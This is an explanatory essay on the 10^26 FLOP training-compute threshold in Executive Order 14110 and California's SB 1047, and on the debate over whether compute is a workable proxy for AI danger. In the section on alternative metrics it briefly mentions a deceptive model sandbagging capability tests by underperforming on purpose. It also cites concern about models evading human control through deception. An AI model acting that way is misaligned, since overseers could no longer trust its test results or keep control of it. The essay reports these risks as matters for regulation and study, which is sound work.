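# The 10^26 FLOP Threshold and the Dispute over Whether Scale Makes AI Dangerous

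## What the 10^26 trigger was and what it required

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, set reporting requirements for any AI model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Ten months later the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that used the same number to determine which AI developers would face much heavier safety duties. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which obligations apply to a model or to the company behind it.

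Both texts addressed catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of mass casualties, very large damage or loss of human control over AI. In 2023 nobody could reliably tell, before training a model, whether it would be dangerous in that sense. Both texts used the count of operations as a proxy because regulators could measure it.

### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of these operations that a chip or a building full of chips performs each second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares an amount of compute to the distance a car has traveled. By that comparison,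 FLOP/s is the car's speed. People often confuse the two, and the difference matters here because the executive order contained thresholds of both kinds.

Nobody has to tally the operations one by one. For a language model of the standard design a short formula comes close:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about 2 operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working backward through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, which adds another 4.

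Meta published the figures needed to estimate the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so training took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25, operations. That is well short of 10^26. To reach the threshold, Meta would have had to train the same model on some 41 trillion tokens, more than two and a half times as many. A developer chooses both the parameter count and the number of tokens in advance, so it can know before training starts whether a model will reach the threshold.

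When each token passes through only part of a model, the formula counts only the active parameters. It also covers only one pretraining run, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out failed attempts and everything that comes afterward. There is no agreed standard for what to include. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that most published estimates cover only the final pretraining run, while the European Union's AI Act also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. When the American texts appeared, the difference was small because fine-tuning took far less compute than pretraining.

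### What the line cost in 2024

In March 2024, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated the cost of training runs at both thresholds in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* Clark started from the Nvidia H100, then Nvidia's newest AI chip, which performs about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in a low-precision 8-bit format. Training runs keep a chip only partly busy, so Clark assumed 40% efficiency, or 8 × 10^14 useful operations a second and 2.88 × 10^18 an hour. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 34.7 million chip-hours, which cost $69.4 million at $2 an hour, a price that assumes a bulk discount. Clark multiplied this by 1.5 to allow for cluster failures and programming mistakes, and arrived at $104 million for 10^26 operations and $10.4 million for 10^25, the European Union's threshold.

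These are rough figures at 2024 prices. On Nvidia's older A100 chips, Clark's estimate for 10^26 operations was $119 million even before the allowance for failures. The 8-bit format also matters, because an H100 runs at about half the speed in the more common 16-bit format, which would roughly double the cost. Neither American text distinguished between low-precision and high-precision operations. Still, the order of magnitude is clear enough. At Clark's rates the Llama 3.1 run would have cost about $40 million, and only a few very well-funded companies could attempt a run at 10^26.

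### Scaling laws and the scaling hypothesis

A scaling law describes the observed tendency of a model's prediction error to fall along a smooth curve as training compute grows. The error is measured as loss, a score for how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The curve is usually close to a power law. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same proportion of the remaining avoidable error, so each further reduction of that proportion takes ten times as much compute as the last. Scaling laws also imply that any compute budget has a best balance between model size and amount of data, and a developer who adds compute without adding data gets a smaller improvement than the curve predicts. The curve does not show which abilities a model will have. Capability, meaning what a model can do as shown by tests or use, also tends to rise with compute, but much less smoothly than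 loss falls.

The scaling hypothesis is the forecast, drawn from these curves, that adding compute, data and size is enough to keep producing more general and more powerful abilities. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a policy paper that also matters for the origin of the 10^26 figure, defines it more weakly, as the expectation that scale will remain "a primary predictor and determinant" of capabilities, which leaves room for other ingredients. One can accept every measured scaling law and still reject the hypothesis, because the measurements stop at the largest model trained so far and concern loss rather than abilities. A large part of the dispute over 10^26 is about how much of the hypothesis a compute threshold depends on. On a modest reading, it depends only on the fact that compute and capability have risen together up to now.

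### Executive Order 14110

Section 4.2(a) of the order (Federal Register, 2023) set out the reporting duties under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. It gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models." The phrase referred to broadly applicable models that might, for instance, help non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control by deception.

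Such a company owed the government information on an ongoing basis about three matters:

- its current and planned training, including its defenses against sophisticated attempts to tamper with the process;
- who owned and held the model weights (the learned parameters, which are all a thief needs in order to run a copy) and how the company guarded them;
- how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to draw harmful behavior out of it, and what the company had done in response.

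The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, companies had to hand over whatever results they had on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, the use of AI to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Section 4.2(a) required companies to report information, but not to pass a test or hold back a model that did badly.

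Section 4.2(b) set the general threshold at 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". A much lower threshold of 10^23 applied to models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences. At Clark's rates, 10^23 operations cost about $104,000, so the lower threshold covered university laboratories, while the general one covered only a handful of companies. The section gives no reason for either figure.

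A separate threshold applied to hardware and was measured in operations per second. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The requirement covered clusters that were housed in a single data center, connected by network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training. That is about 50,000 H100 chips, using Clark's 8-bit figure. Such a cluster could reach the 10^26-operation threshold for reporting a model in under 12 days at its theoretical maximum, or in 29 days at 40% efficiency.

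Section 4.2(c) of the order also used 10^26, this time for foreign customers of American cloud companies. The Commerce Department was to propose rules requiring cloud providers to report any foreign person who rented their machines to train a large model that could be useful for malicious hacking. Until the department worked out a better test, a model counted as useful for hacking if its training took more than 10^26 operations on a cluster of the size just described.

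All of these numbers were placeholders. Section 4.2(b) directed the secretary of commerce, in consultation with the secretaries of state, defense and energy and the director of national intelligence, to define the technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly. The figures in the order applied only "until such technical conditions are defined". The text therefore does not support treating 10^26 as the government's settled view of where danger begins, as both critics and defenders have often done.

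### SB 1047's covered model

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), on February 7, 2024, and the two chambers of the California Legislature passed its final version on August 28 and 29. That version regulated developers of "covered models". Until January 1, 2027, a model qualified if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million. The developer was to reasonably assess the cost from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training.

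The bill applied only to training runs that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost. By Clark's figure, a run of exactly 10^26 operations costs $104 million, just over the cost threshold. Without the allowance for failures, it costs $69 million, and a developer would have to use about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. As computing gets cheaper, the cost threshold alone determines which runs are covered. If the price per operation fell to half of Clark's higher figure, $100 million would buy about 1.9 × 10^26 operations, and the bill would cover only runs above that size.

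A company could also create a covered model by fine-tuning an existing one, which means adjusting its weights by training it on more data. The fine-tuning had to use at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. That much compute cost $20 million to $30 million at 2024 prices, so any fine-tuning that met the compute condition also met the cost condition. A company that met both became the developer of the new model, with all the duties that followed.

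Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down fully, and adopt a written safety protocol. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. Throughout, it had to undergo annual outside audits (from 2026), submit signed statements of compliance to the state, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. Training compute also determined the maximum fines. A first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could cost up to 10% of the market price of the compute used to train the model, and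 later ones up to 30%.

The 10^26 figure was open to revision from 2027. California's Government Operations Agency was to issue new compute thresholds by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, subject to approval by a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. If the agency did nothing, the old thresholds stayed in force. In setting new ones, it had to consider comparable federal thresholds, the views of academics, industry and open-source developers, and the amount of compute used to train covered models "identified as being reasonably likely to cause or materially enable a critical harm". That last factor is a little circular, because covered models were already above the threshold. A dangerous model below it could influence the number only through the agency's more general mandate to keep up with the science.

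The agency could not change the $100 million figure, which adjusted automatically for inflation. The law blog Inside Global Tech interprets the cost condition as a way to exempt small companies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) cited the condition when it defended the bill that June, noting that only future legislation could change the figure.

### The clause that dropped out

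Wiener's first draft, then titled the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (California Legislature, 2024), had no cost condition. It covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", or if it could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on the benchmarks, or standard tests, that developers commonly use for leading models. It also covered models that fell short on a particular benchmark but had similar general capability.

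Read literally, the words "in 2024" limited the operations test to models from a single year. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) explained in a footnote to its April analysis that the words were left over from earlier drafting and that Wiener had agreed to remove them. The amended text of April 16, by then titled *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), used 2024 as a benchmark instead. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to match or beat a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024.

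Unlike a fixed number, that second test would have covered smaller training runs over time, because algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method, steadily lowers the training compute needed to match a 2024 model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that, for language models, this progress is equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. If that pace held for three years, it would amount to four doublings, a factor of 16. A 2027 model trained with about 6 × 10^24 operations could then match a 2024 model trained with 10^26, and the April text would have covered it. At Clark's prices, such a model would cost about $6.5 million.

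By the Assembly committee's hearing on June 18, the $100 million condition had replaced the performance clause. The change made the bill far more predictable for small developers, since a company that spent $6.5 million could be certain it had no duties. It also meant that the threshold no longer depended on what models could do. After June, technical progress could only make models below the threshold more capable, and cheaper chips could only increase the compute needed to reach $100 million. Only the agency's annual review could still correct for the first problem, and it would not start until 2027.

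### Where 10^26 came from

The 10^26 figure appeared in print almost four months before Biden signed the order. *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023, uses it in an appendix on how a regulator might define the models that need oversight. The paper first gives an example of a simple rule, under which any broadly capable model trained with more than, say, 10^26 operations would count as potentially dangerous, though it expressly makes no definite recommendation. It then describes an exemption under which models below 10^26 could be free of regulation from the outset, so that small companies and academics need not wonder whether the rules applied to them.

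Using the threshold to exempt smaller models requires a much weaker assumption than using it to trigger requirements for larger ones. The exemption is justified if models below the threshold are very unlikely to be dangerous, whether or not those above it are. Much of the later debate would have been more productive if both sides had distinguished between these two uses.

Two other details of the appendix anticipate California's bill. A footnote puts the cost of 10^26 operations at nearly or more than $100 million, the same figure that SB 1047 later made a condition. Because algorithmic progress might erode any fixed number, the paper also suggests that a threshold could decline by formula as new models improved on standard benchmarks, much as other laws adjust dollar amounts for inflation. The performance clause in the bill's April text would have had roughly that effect.

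None of this proves that the White House drafters took the figure from the paper. Two groups could easily settle on the same round power of ten, and the order does not explain how the figure was derived. Whoever chose it first probably did so because of where it stood relative to existing models. OpenAI has not disclosed the training compute of GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, but outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10^25 operations. The 10^26 line was about five times higher, or roughly one year of growth, since training compute for notable models had been increasing four- to fivefold a year. *Frontier AI Regulation* judged that no broadly capable model then in existence appeared to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities, and a line just above the largest of them exempted them all while covering their successors. As late as June 2024, the Assembly committee described SB 1047 as aimed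 at models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

The figure was not based on measurements at 10^26 operations, because no one had a model of that size to test. Judging by the appendix, the people who proposed the number knew they were choosing a convenient place to start looking.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. Foley & Lardner (2024) reported that his objections included which models the bill covered. President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office.

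## The case for training compute as a workable proxy for danger

Neither the executive order nor SB 1047 survived, but the reasoning behind them did. Its fullest statement was *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford, published while the order was in force and the bill was still before the legislature. The paper argued that training compute was the most suitable metric then available for identifying the general-purpose models that deserve a regulator's attention. It also called training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. The two judgments are compatible because Heim and Koessler proposed only a limited role for the metric.

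### From compute to harm

Supporters of compute thresholds argue that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and that a more capable model can do more damage if somebody misuses it or if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Because nobody can yet test reliably for the worst kinds of damage, they conclude that regulators should start by examining the models trained with the most compute.

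Heim and Koessler also expect capable models to be riskier because more people use them and rely on them for more important work, so an ordinary failure does more harm.

The defenders knew that these connections were all loose. On a few tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones, at least until developers scaled them up further. Other abilities seem to appear suddenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model whose small versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test. The score jumped well above chance once training reached about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a near miss. The defenders reply that all-or-nothing outcomes, such as whether a car crashes, are often the ones that matter.

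Sudden jumps in ability are part of the case for using training compute as a proxy for danger. Compute gives a rough idea of how good a model will be overall, but not of which particular abilities it will have. If regulators could forecast those abilities, they would have much less reason to examine the largest models.

The connection between capability and harm is even looser, because harm depends heavily on factors outside the model. Heim and Koessler mention how many people are willing and able to cause harm, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope with attacks and emergencies. A model with the same capabilities could become less dangerous over time if society prepared for it.

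The argument requires only that the first model with some catastrophic ability will probably be one of the largest of its time. It can still hold if some models above 10^26 operations are harmless and some below are dangerous.

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published by the AI policy publication Transformer in October 2024, made this case most directly. It focused on "anticipated" risks, which come from abilities that models did not yet have but might soon acquire, such as giving an amateur real help with a biological weapon. The article conceded that small models sometimes outperform larger ones. But the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, and the big companies were betting on still larger runs, so new dangers would probably appear in the largest models first. Models also tended to arrive in waves of similar size and ability, so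 a regulator could draw a line in the gap between waves, and the article suggested the gap between GPT-4 and its successor. Developers would test every model above the line, and if the tests found nothing dangerous, the government would raise it and wait for the next wave.

This only concerns where a danger first appears. The article openly set aside what to do once algorithmic progress brought the same ability to smaller, cheaper models.

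### What makes compute convenient

Much of Heim and Koessler's case for training compute is practical. They list six features of it and call its correlation with risk the most important and perhaps the most controversial. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, had just published an essay disputing that correlation. The other five features would matter little without it, but they explain why anyone would choose compute over a metric that tracks danger more closely.

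One advantage of compute is that it is easy to measure, from the model's design or from records of chip use, and the result is a single number. Compute counts from different years can be compared, whereas benchmarks go out of date as models master them. Heim and Koessler thought that small differences in accounting hardly mattered because the largest runs were growing so fast.

Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pretraining compute, a choice that has held up poorly. Their reasons were that researchers had derived the scaling laws from pretraining, that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% more compute, and that recounting every fine-tuned version would have burdened many small developers. They knew that later enhancements could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They suggested that regulators allow for future gains by setting the threshold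 perhaps ten times lower, and they did not expect a small model to surpass several generations of larger ones.

Heim and Koessler also considered compute thresholds hard to evade. With a given design and training method, a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model, and presumably a less dangerous one. Algorithmic progress also lets capable models fall below the threshold, but they do not count that as evasion. That distinction matters for judging whether a company has cheated, but much less for safety, since the regulator overlooks the model either way.

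There are also ways to stay below the line on purpose. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examined four of them:

- heavy fine-tuning of a model that sits below the threshold, which the executive order did not clearly count;
- reuse of an existing model, for instance by distillation (training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one), which they estimate can save up to about ten times the training compute;
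- enlarging a trained model instead of starting a bigger one from scratch, which saves 20% to 76%;
- spending more compute when the model runs, where 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can replace roughly 100 times the training compute.

These estimates are rough, because they come from experiments not designed to measure such savings. If they are right, a developer using 10^25 operations and distillation could match a model trained with 10^26. Matteo Pistillo, who also co-wrote *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, and Pablo Villalobos proposed counting these techniques and adjusting for the compute they save, rather than abandoning thresholds. That would close much of the gap, but the measure would no longer be a simple count of operations.

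The defenders worry less about outright concealment. Transformer called it very unlikely that a company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it when it had a good chance of getting caught.

Developers also know a model's training compute in advance, which is probably the strongest of these arguments. Some precautions, especially protecting the model weights from theft, have to be in place during training, so a test of the finished model comes too late to trigger them.

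Outsiders can also check a training compute figure. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they could confirm roughly how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or training data. To verify a capability test, an outsider would need far more access and might have to run the test again.

Training compute tracks cost, so a high threshold excludes universities and most start-ups without naming them. This advantage fades over time. The compute a dollar buys was doubling roughly every two years, so a fixed threshold gradually reaches companies with smaller budgets.

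### The alternatives

Heim and Koessler compared training compute with ten other metrics. The table gives their ratings for the six most relevant to the dispute. "Effective compute" is training compute adjusted for algorithmic progress.

| Metric | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of evasion | Available before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes |
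| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes |

Two people who favored compute thresholds made the ratings, which they describe as a first pass. Even so, they rated three alternatives above compute on the most important criterion, how well a measure tracks risk, and a fourth above it for some risks. Compute comes out ahead overall because it does well on every other criterion.

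Risk estimates try to measure directly what regulators care about. But there is little historical data, and a general-purpose model could cause harm in an enormous number of ways, so the estimates rest on expert judgment and may leave out the scenario that matters. Heim and Koessler thought them too immature to be the sole basis for a decision.

The most serious rival to training compute as a proxy for danger is capability testing, mainly through benchmarks with standard questions and red-teaming by experts. A successful test shows that a model can do something, but a failed one does not show that it cannot, because a small change in the wording of a question can change the answer. Several benchmarks compete to measure the same ability, so a company can choose the one that suits it. A company could also train a model to do badly on a known test, and a deceptive model might underperform on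 its own, which researchers call sandbagging. Testing whether a model could help with biological weapons requires specialists and sensitive information. In 2024 the first paper on testing for dangerous capabilities was only about a year old.

Effective compute adjusts for algorithmic progress, the main reason a plain compute count becomes outdated. But someone has to choose the performance measure for the adjustment, and publishing the result could reveal a company's methods to its competitors. The parameter count is easy to obtain, but some designs raise it without making the model more capable, and developers can trim parameters after training with little loss. The number of users is a good guide to the scale of accidents, but it doesn't help with a model that is stolen before release.

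Without the last column, capability tests would look much better. The case for compute is therefore strongest for duties that start before or during training, and weaker for decisions about release, when there is a finished model to test. Even then, someone has to decide which models to test. Transformer pointed out that requiring full tests of every new model would ruin many start-ups and produce thousands of evaluations of models that nobody had reason to fear. Those who wanted to measure danger directly instead of using compute seldom explained how they would avoid this.

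### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler propose that a crude metric such as training compute should trigger only light, provisional requirements, and that burdensome or final ones should wait for a better metric. Developers who train a model above the compute threshold would have to notify the government and test the model, and the test results would determine which safeguards the law requires. A few precautions, such as strong security for the model weights, could apply on the basis of compute alone, as long as a developer could drop them after showing that the model was harmless.

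They also wanted most AI law to ignore compute. A small model can discriminate against job applicants or infringe copyright just as a large one can.

Regulators in other fields already screen this way. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks to society. The cutoff does not imply that a platform becomes harmful at exactly that size. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins its ecological assessments by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and studies the site more thoroughly only if it does.

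The executive order fitted this scheme closely, since it only required companies to report. The EU's AI Act fits it in a different way. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but the provider can argue that it does not, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold. Heim and Koessler hold that stricter requirements call for a higher threshold, other things being equal, but the European threshold is ten times lower than the American one was and carries heavier duties, including model evaluations and the mitigation of systemic risks. They still judged both laws mostly consistent with their proposal, partly because they expected later guidance to vary the European duties according to test results.

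### The speed limit

The legal defense of 10^26 begins by granting that the exact number is arbitrary. In April 2025, Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo commented on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, written by a group advising California on frontier models. They published their comments through the Institute for Law & AI, though in their own names (Arnold and Bernardo 2025). They observed that a speed limit of 65 miles per hour is somewhat arbitrary, since 66 would do as well. Most things that governments regulate vary continuously, but governments still draw lines because a rule has to apply to some people and not to others.

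Comparing the threshold to a speed limit answers one complaint, that nothing special happens at 10^26. But people accept speed limits because they agree that faster cars do more damage, while critics of the threshold dispute that more compute makes models more dangerous. The analogy also works better for small differences than for the tenfold gap in compute between 10^25 and 10^26, which in 2024 determined whether a law covered several existing models or none.

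Arnold and Bernardo put more weight on updating the threshold. They expected any fixed threshold to become obsolete by default, because it would cover large models that had proved harmless, miss small ones that had become dangerous, or both. They complained that the final draft of SB 1047 had no mechanism for updating apart from an inflation adjustment. That was true of the $100 million condition, but the bill did allow a state agency to revise the compute figure from 2027. They also reminded legislators that a law can relieve overburdened companies without changing the threshold, by imposing fewer duties on small firms or releasing a model from its duties after months of use without trouble.

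### How much error a duty can bear

How accurate a proxy needs to be depends on what happens to a model that crosses the threshold. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) center their defense on this point in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how developers go about it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a good reason to delay substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason not to delay process rules, because registration and disclosure produce the missing evidence.

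If a government requires developers to register any model above a compute threshold, and the threshold turns out to be a bad guide to danger, some companies will have filled in forms for no reason. Casper and colleagues call that risk practically negligible compared with the large-scale harms that AI might cause. They do not extend the argument to rules that block a model's release, which they think require a careful weighing of costs and benefits.

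A little arithmetic shows how far apart the two cases are. Let *p* be the probability that a model above the line is dangerous, *b* the benefit of applying a duty to a dangerous model, and *c* the cost of the duty for each model covered. The duty is worth imposing when

*p* × *b* > *c*

In an invented example, blocking a dangerous model prevents $10 billion of damage, and blocking any model costs $1 billion in lost value. A ban then makes sense only if more than one in ten models above the threshold is dangerous. A report costs $1 million and prevents nothing by itself, but if it leads someone to stop a dangerous model one time in ten, it prevents an average of $1 billion of damage per dangerous model. It then pays for itself if one model in a thousand is dangerous. With these numbers, a reporting rule can use a proxy a hundred times less precise than a ban requires.

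The argument is strongest for simple registration. Casper and colleagues set out 15 goals for process regulation, and some go well beyond registration, such as independent risk assessments of every frontier system. They defend the most burdensome requirements by arguing that leading developers had already promised to meet them voluntarily. That defense holds only while the threshold is high enough to exclude all other developers. In response to the worry that disclosure will lead to heavier regulation later, they argue that any such regulation would come about because the information persuaded elected officials, which is how evidence-based policy should work.

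Everything in section 4.2(a) of the executive order was process regulation in this sense, so the defense covers it well. SB 1047 is a harder case. Its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk was substantive, but it depended on the developer's assessment of the model, which is consistent with using compute as a first filter. Its requirements for security, a full shutdown capability and annual audits applied to every covered model, regardless of test results. Heim and Koessler's allowance for precautions could justify the security measures and perhaps the shutdown capability, but it does not easily justify annual audits of a model that has passed its tests.

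### Where the argument could give way

Testing corrects the mistake when a harmless model crosses the threshold, but a dangerous model that stays below it goes untested, and no later stage catches the error. A weaker correlation between compute and capability therefore does its damage through the dangerous models that the filter misses, and lightening the duties on models above the threshold does not reduce that damage.

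By 2025 the defenders themselves accepted that this correlation had weakened. Heim, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, also worked on a 2025 study with the same main title, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues), for the European Commission's research service. The study attributes the weakening to models spending additional compute on reasoning before they answer and learning from text that other models have generated. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, which the research group Epoch AI wrote with policy staff from Google DeepMind, reports that pretraining took 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, but that other stages have since grown in importance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pretraining compute as its example of a regulatory proxy that has gone wrong. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, goes further and rejects the claim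 that training compute determines capability at the frontier.

Ansari still considers compute thresholds a useful first screen, and Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to go on emerging where developers use the most compute. If a new training method makes everyone's compute five times as productive, a fixed threshold no longer marks the same level of capability, but the largest run is still likely to produce the strongest model. The screen fails when methods spread unevenly and a developer with a much smaller budget overtakes the leaders. Distillation is less of a problem when the original model was above the threshold, because regulators will already have had a chance to examine that model.

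If capability turned out to be a poor predictor of harm, regulators who relied on compute would spend their time on powerful models that were safe. Regulators who relied on benchmarks would do the same, so this possibility gives no reason to prefer one metric over the other. Cheap, reliable tests for dangerous abilities would weaken the argument for compute, because a government could require them for far more models. Compute would then matter mainly for precautions during training.

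In response to the weakened correlation, Erben and colleagues recommended using the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, and no longer trying to track a fixed level of capability. They also recommended counting, by default, all computation that directly contributes to updating a released model's parameters, whereas Heim had earlier wanted to count only pretraining.

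A threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models has to rise, because the number of models above any fixed line keeps growing. In 2017 only two models had used more than 10^23 operations, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* puts the later number at over 200. A threshold meant to catch every model above a given level of danger may instead have to fall to keep up with algorithmic progress, and a lower threshold covers companies that cannot easily bear the cost. Heim and Koessler had already described these opposite pressures in 2024. Arnold and Bernardo proposed that legislators write the threshold's purpose into the law, for example by limiting updates to the most advanced models to date. Executive Order 14110 did not specify whether updates should raise or lower the figure.

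## The case that the threshold assumes an unproven scaling hypothesis

Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time matters only if compute is the right thing to measure. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argued that nobody had shown that it was. The essay, published in July 2024 while SB 1047 was before the California Assembly, is the fullest statement of the view that lawmakers had written a contested theory of AI progress into law.

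Hooker's central question is whether a model's risk profile changes at some "inflection point of compute". If it does, legislators can set a threshold there, but if risk grows gradually with compute or depends mostly on other things, 10^26 FLOP doesn't correspond to any particular change in risk. Neither the executive order nor the EU's AI Act explains its number, and Hooker found no clear scientific support for either number.

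Hooker ran Cohere For AI, the research lab of Cohere, a Toronto company that builds and sells language models. Cohere published a shorter version of the argument for policymakers the same month, as *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). The company had a commercial interest in the question, though it is hard to say in which direction. Two of the small models that do better in the essay's comparisons, Command R and Aya 23, are Cohere's own, and a firm that sells small models benefits if people believe that size is not what counts. But a fixed threshold of 10^26 exempts any firm that trains only models below it, while the moving threshold that Hooker prefers could cover some of those firms. Hooker also asked people with opposing views for comments, and thanks Heim and Markus Anderljung, the lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, for theirs.

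### Whether bigger is always better

The computer scientist Rich Sutton made the best-known case for scale in 2019. His "bitter lesson" is that methods that use more computing power have kept beating methods that build in human knowledge. Hooker agrees that this describes the previous decade well, but thinks scaling is popular partly because it is convenient. A bigger model fits into quarterly planning and is less risky to propose than a new technique.

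The essay counters Sutton with pairs of models in which the smaller one performs better. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, does worse than Llama-3 8B, Command R 35B and Gemma 27B. Aya 23 8B easily beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. Hooker also tracked the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models. Over two years, the average score of the best daily entry with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from 38.59% to 77.15%, and more and more large models scored below the best small one. Hooker reused the pairs in a later essay, *On the slow death of scaling*, which Dubach (2026) discusses in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*.

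These comparisons are less damaging to compute thresholds than they look, because they are based on parameters, while the laws set thresholds in operations. Falcon's developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, and Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion. By the usual formula of 6 × parameters × tokens, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations and Llama-3 8B about 7 × 10^23. Llama-3 8B still performed better with a fifth of the compute, which supports Hooker, but that gap is much smaller than the more than twentyfold gap in parameters. BLOOM's developers used only about 350 billion tokens, so it took about 3.7 × 10^23 operations, fewer than Llama-3 8B. Scaling laws predict that such a large model will do badly with so little training.

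The winners were also newer than the losers, by a few months in Falcon's case and by almost two years in BLOOM's, so the pairs mostly show algorithmic progress, which the defenders accept. All of these models were trained with well under 10^25 operations. They show that compute is a poor way to rank models in the middle of the field, but they provide little evidence about models at the very top.

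Another of Hooker's examples has a similar weakness. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats, and a year later another team did the same with two cores and four graphics chips. But a graphics chip does far more arithmetic per second than an ordinary core, so the second team may have needed nearly as many operations as the first, even with much less hardware.

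### What else makes a model better

Hooker's explanation of why small models improved is a stronger argument than the pairs themselves. Developers learned to remove duplicates and low-quality text from their training data, which lets a model reach the same performance with less training. They also fine-tuned models on instructions and human preferences, trained small models on text written by larger ones, and gave finished models tools, search and longer inputs. Most of these steps add few operations to the training total, and some add none.

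A network's architecture, or basic design, can change how much performance a given amount of compute produces. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across every part of an image, transformed image recognition after 2012 and made forecasts based on earlier designs useless. Hooker expects this to happen again because today's networks learn inefficiently. A network usually sees every training example equally often and minimizes its average error, so even a small network learns common patterns early. Rare patterns give it only a faint signal. Much of the benefit of extra size therefore comes from learning rare cases, which are a small fraction of the data.

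That last point may support the threshold's defenders as much as it supports Hooker. Detailed knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous is rare in any large body of text. If scale mainly adds rare knowledge, the largest models are a sensible place to look for it.

Hooker also doubts that anyone can forecast abilities from compute accurately enough to set a threshold. Scaling laws predict loss rather than abilities, and researchers have had trouble reproducing even those predictions under slightly different assumptions about the data. Each data point requires a whole training run, so a published "law" often rests on fewer than 100 of them. Forecasts of performance on actual tasks have a mixed record, and researchers dispute whether some abilities appear suddenly. Hooker reports that code generation has followed a fairly predictable curve over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while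 other abilities have been erratic. A legislator who fixes a number for years has to extrapolate much further than a developer planning its next run, and forecasts are worst at that range.

The exception for code is a problem for this argument because coding skill bears directly on cyberattacks, one of the dangers the executive order named.

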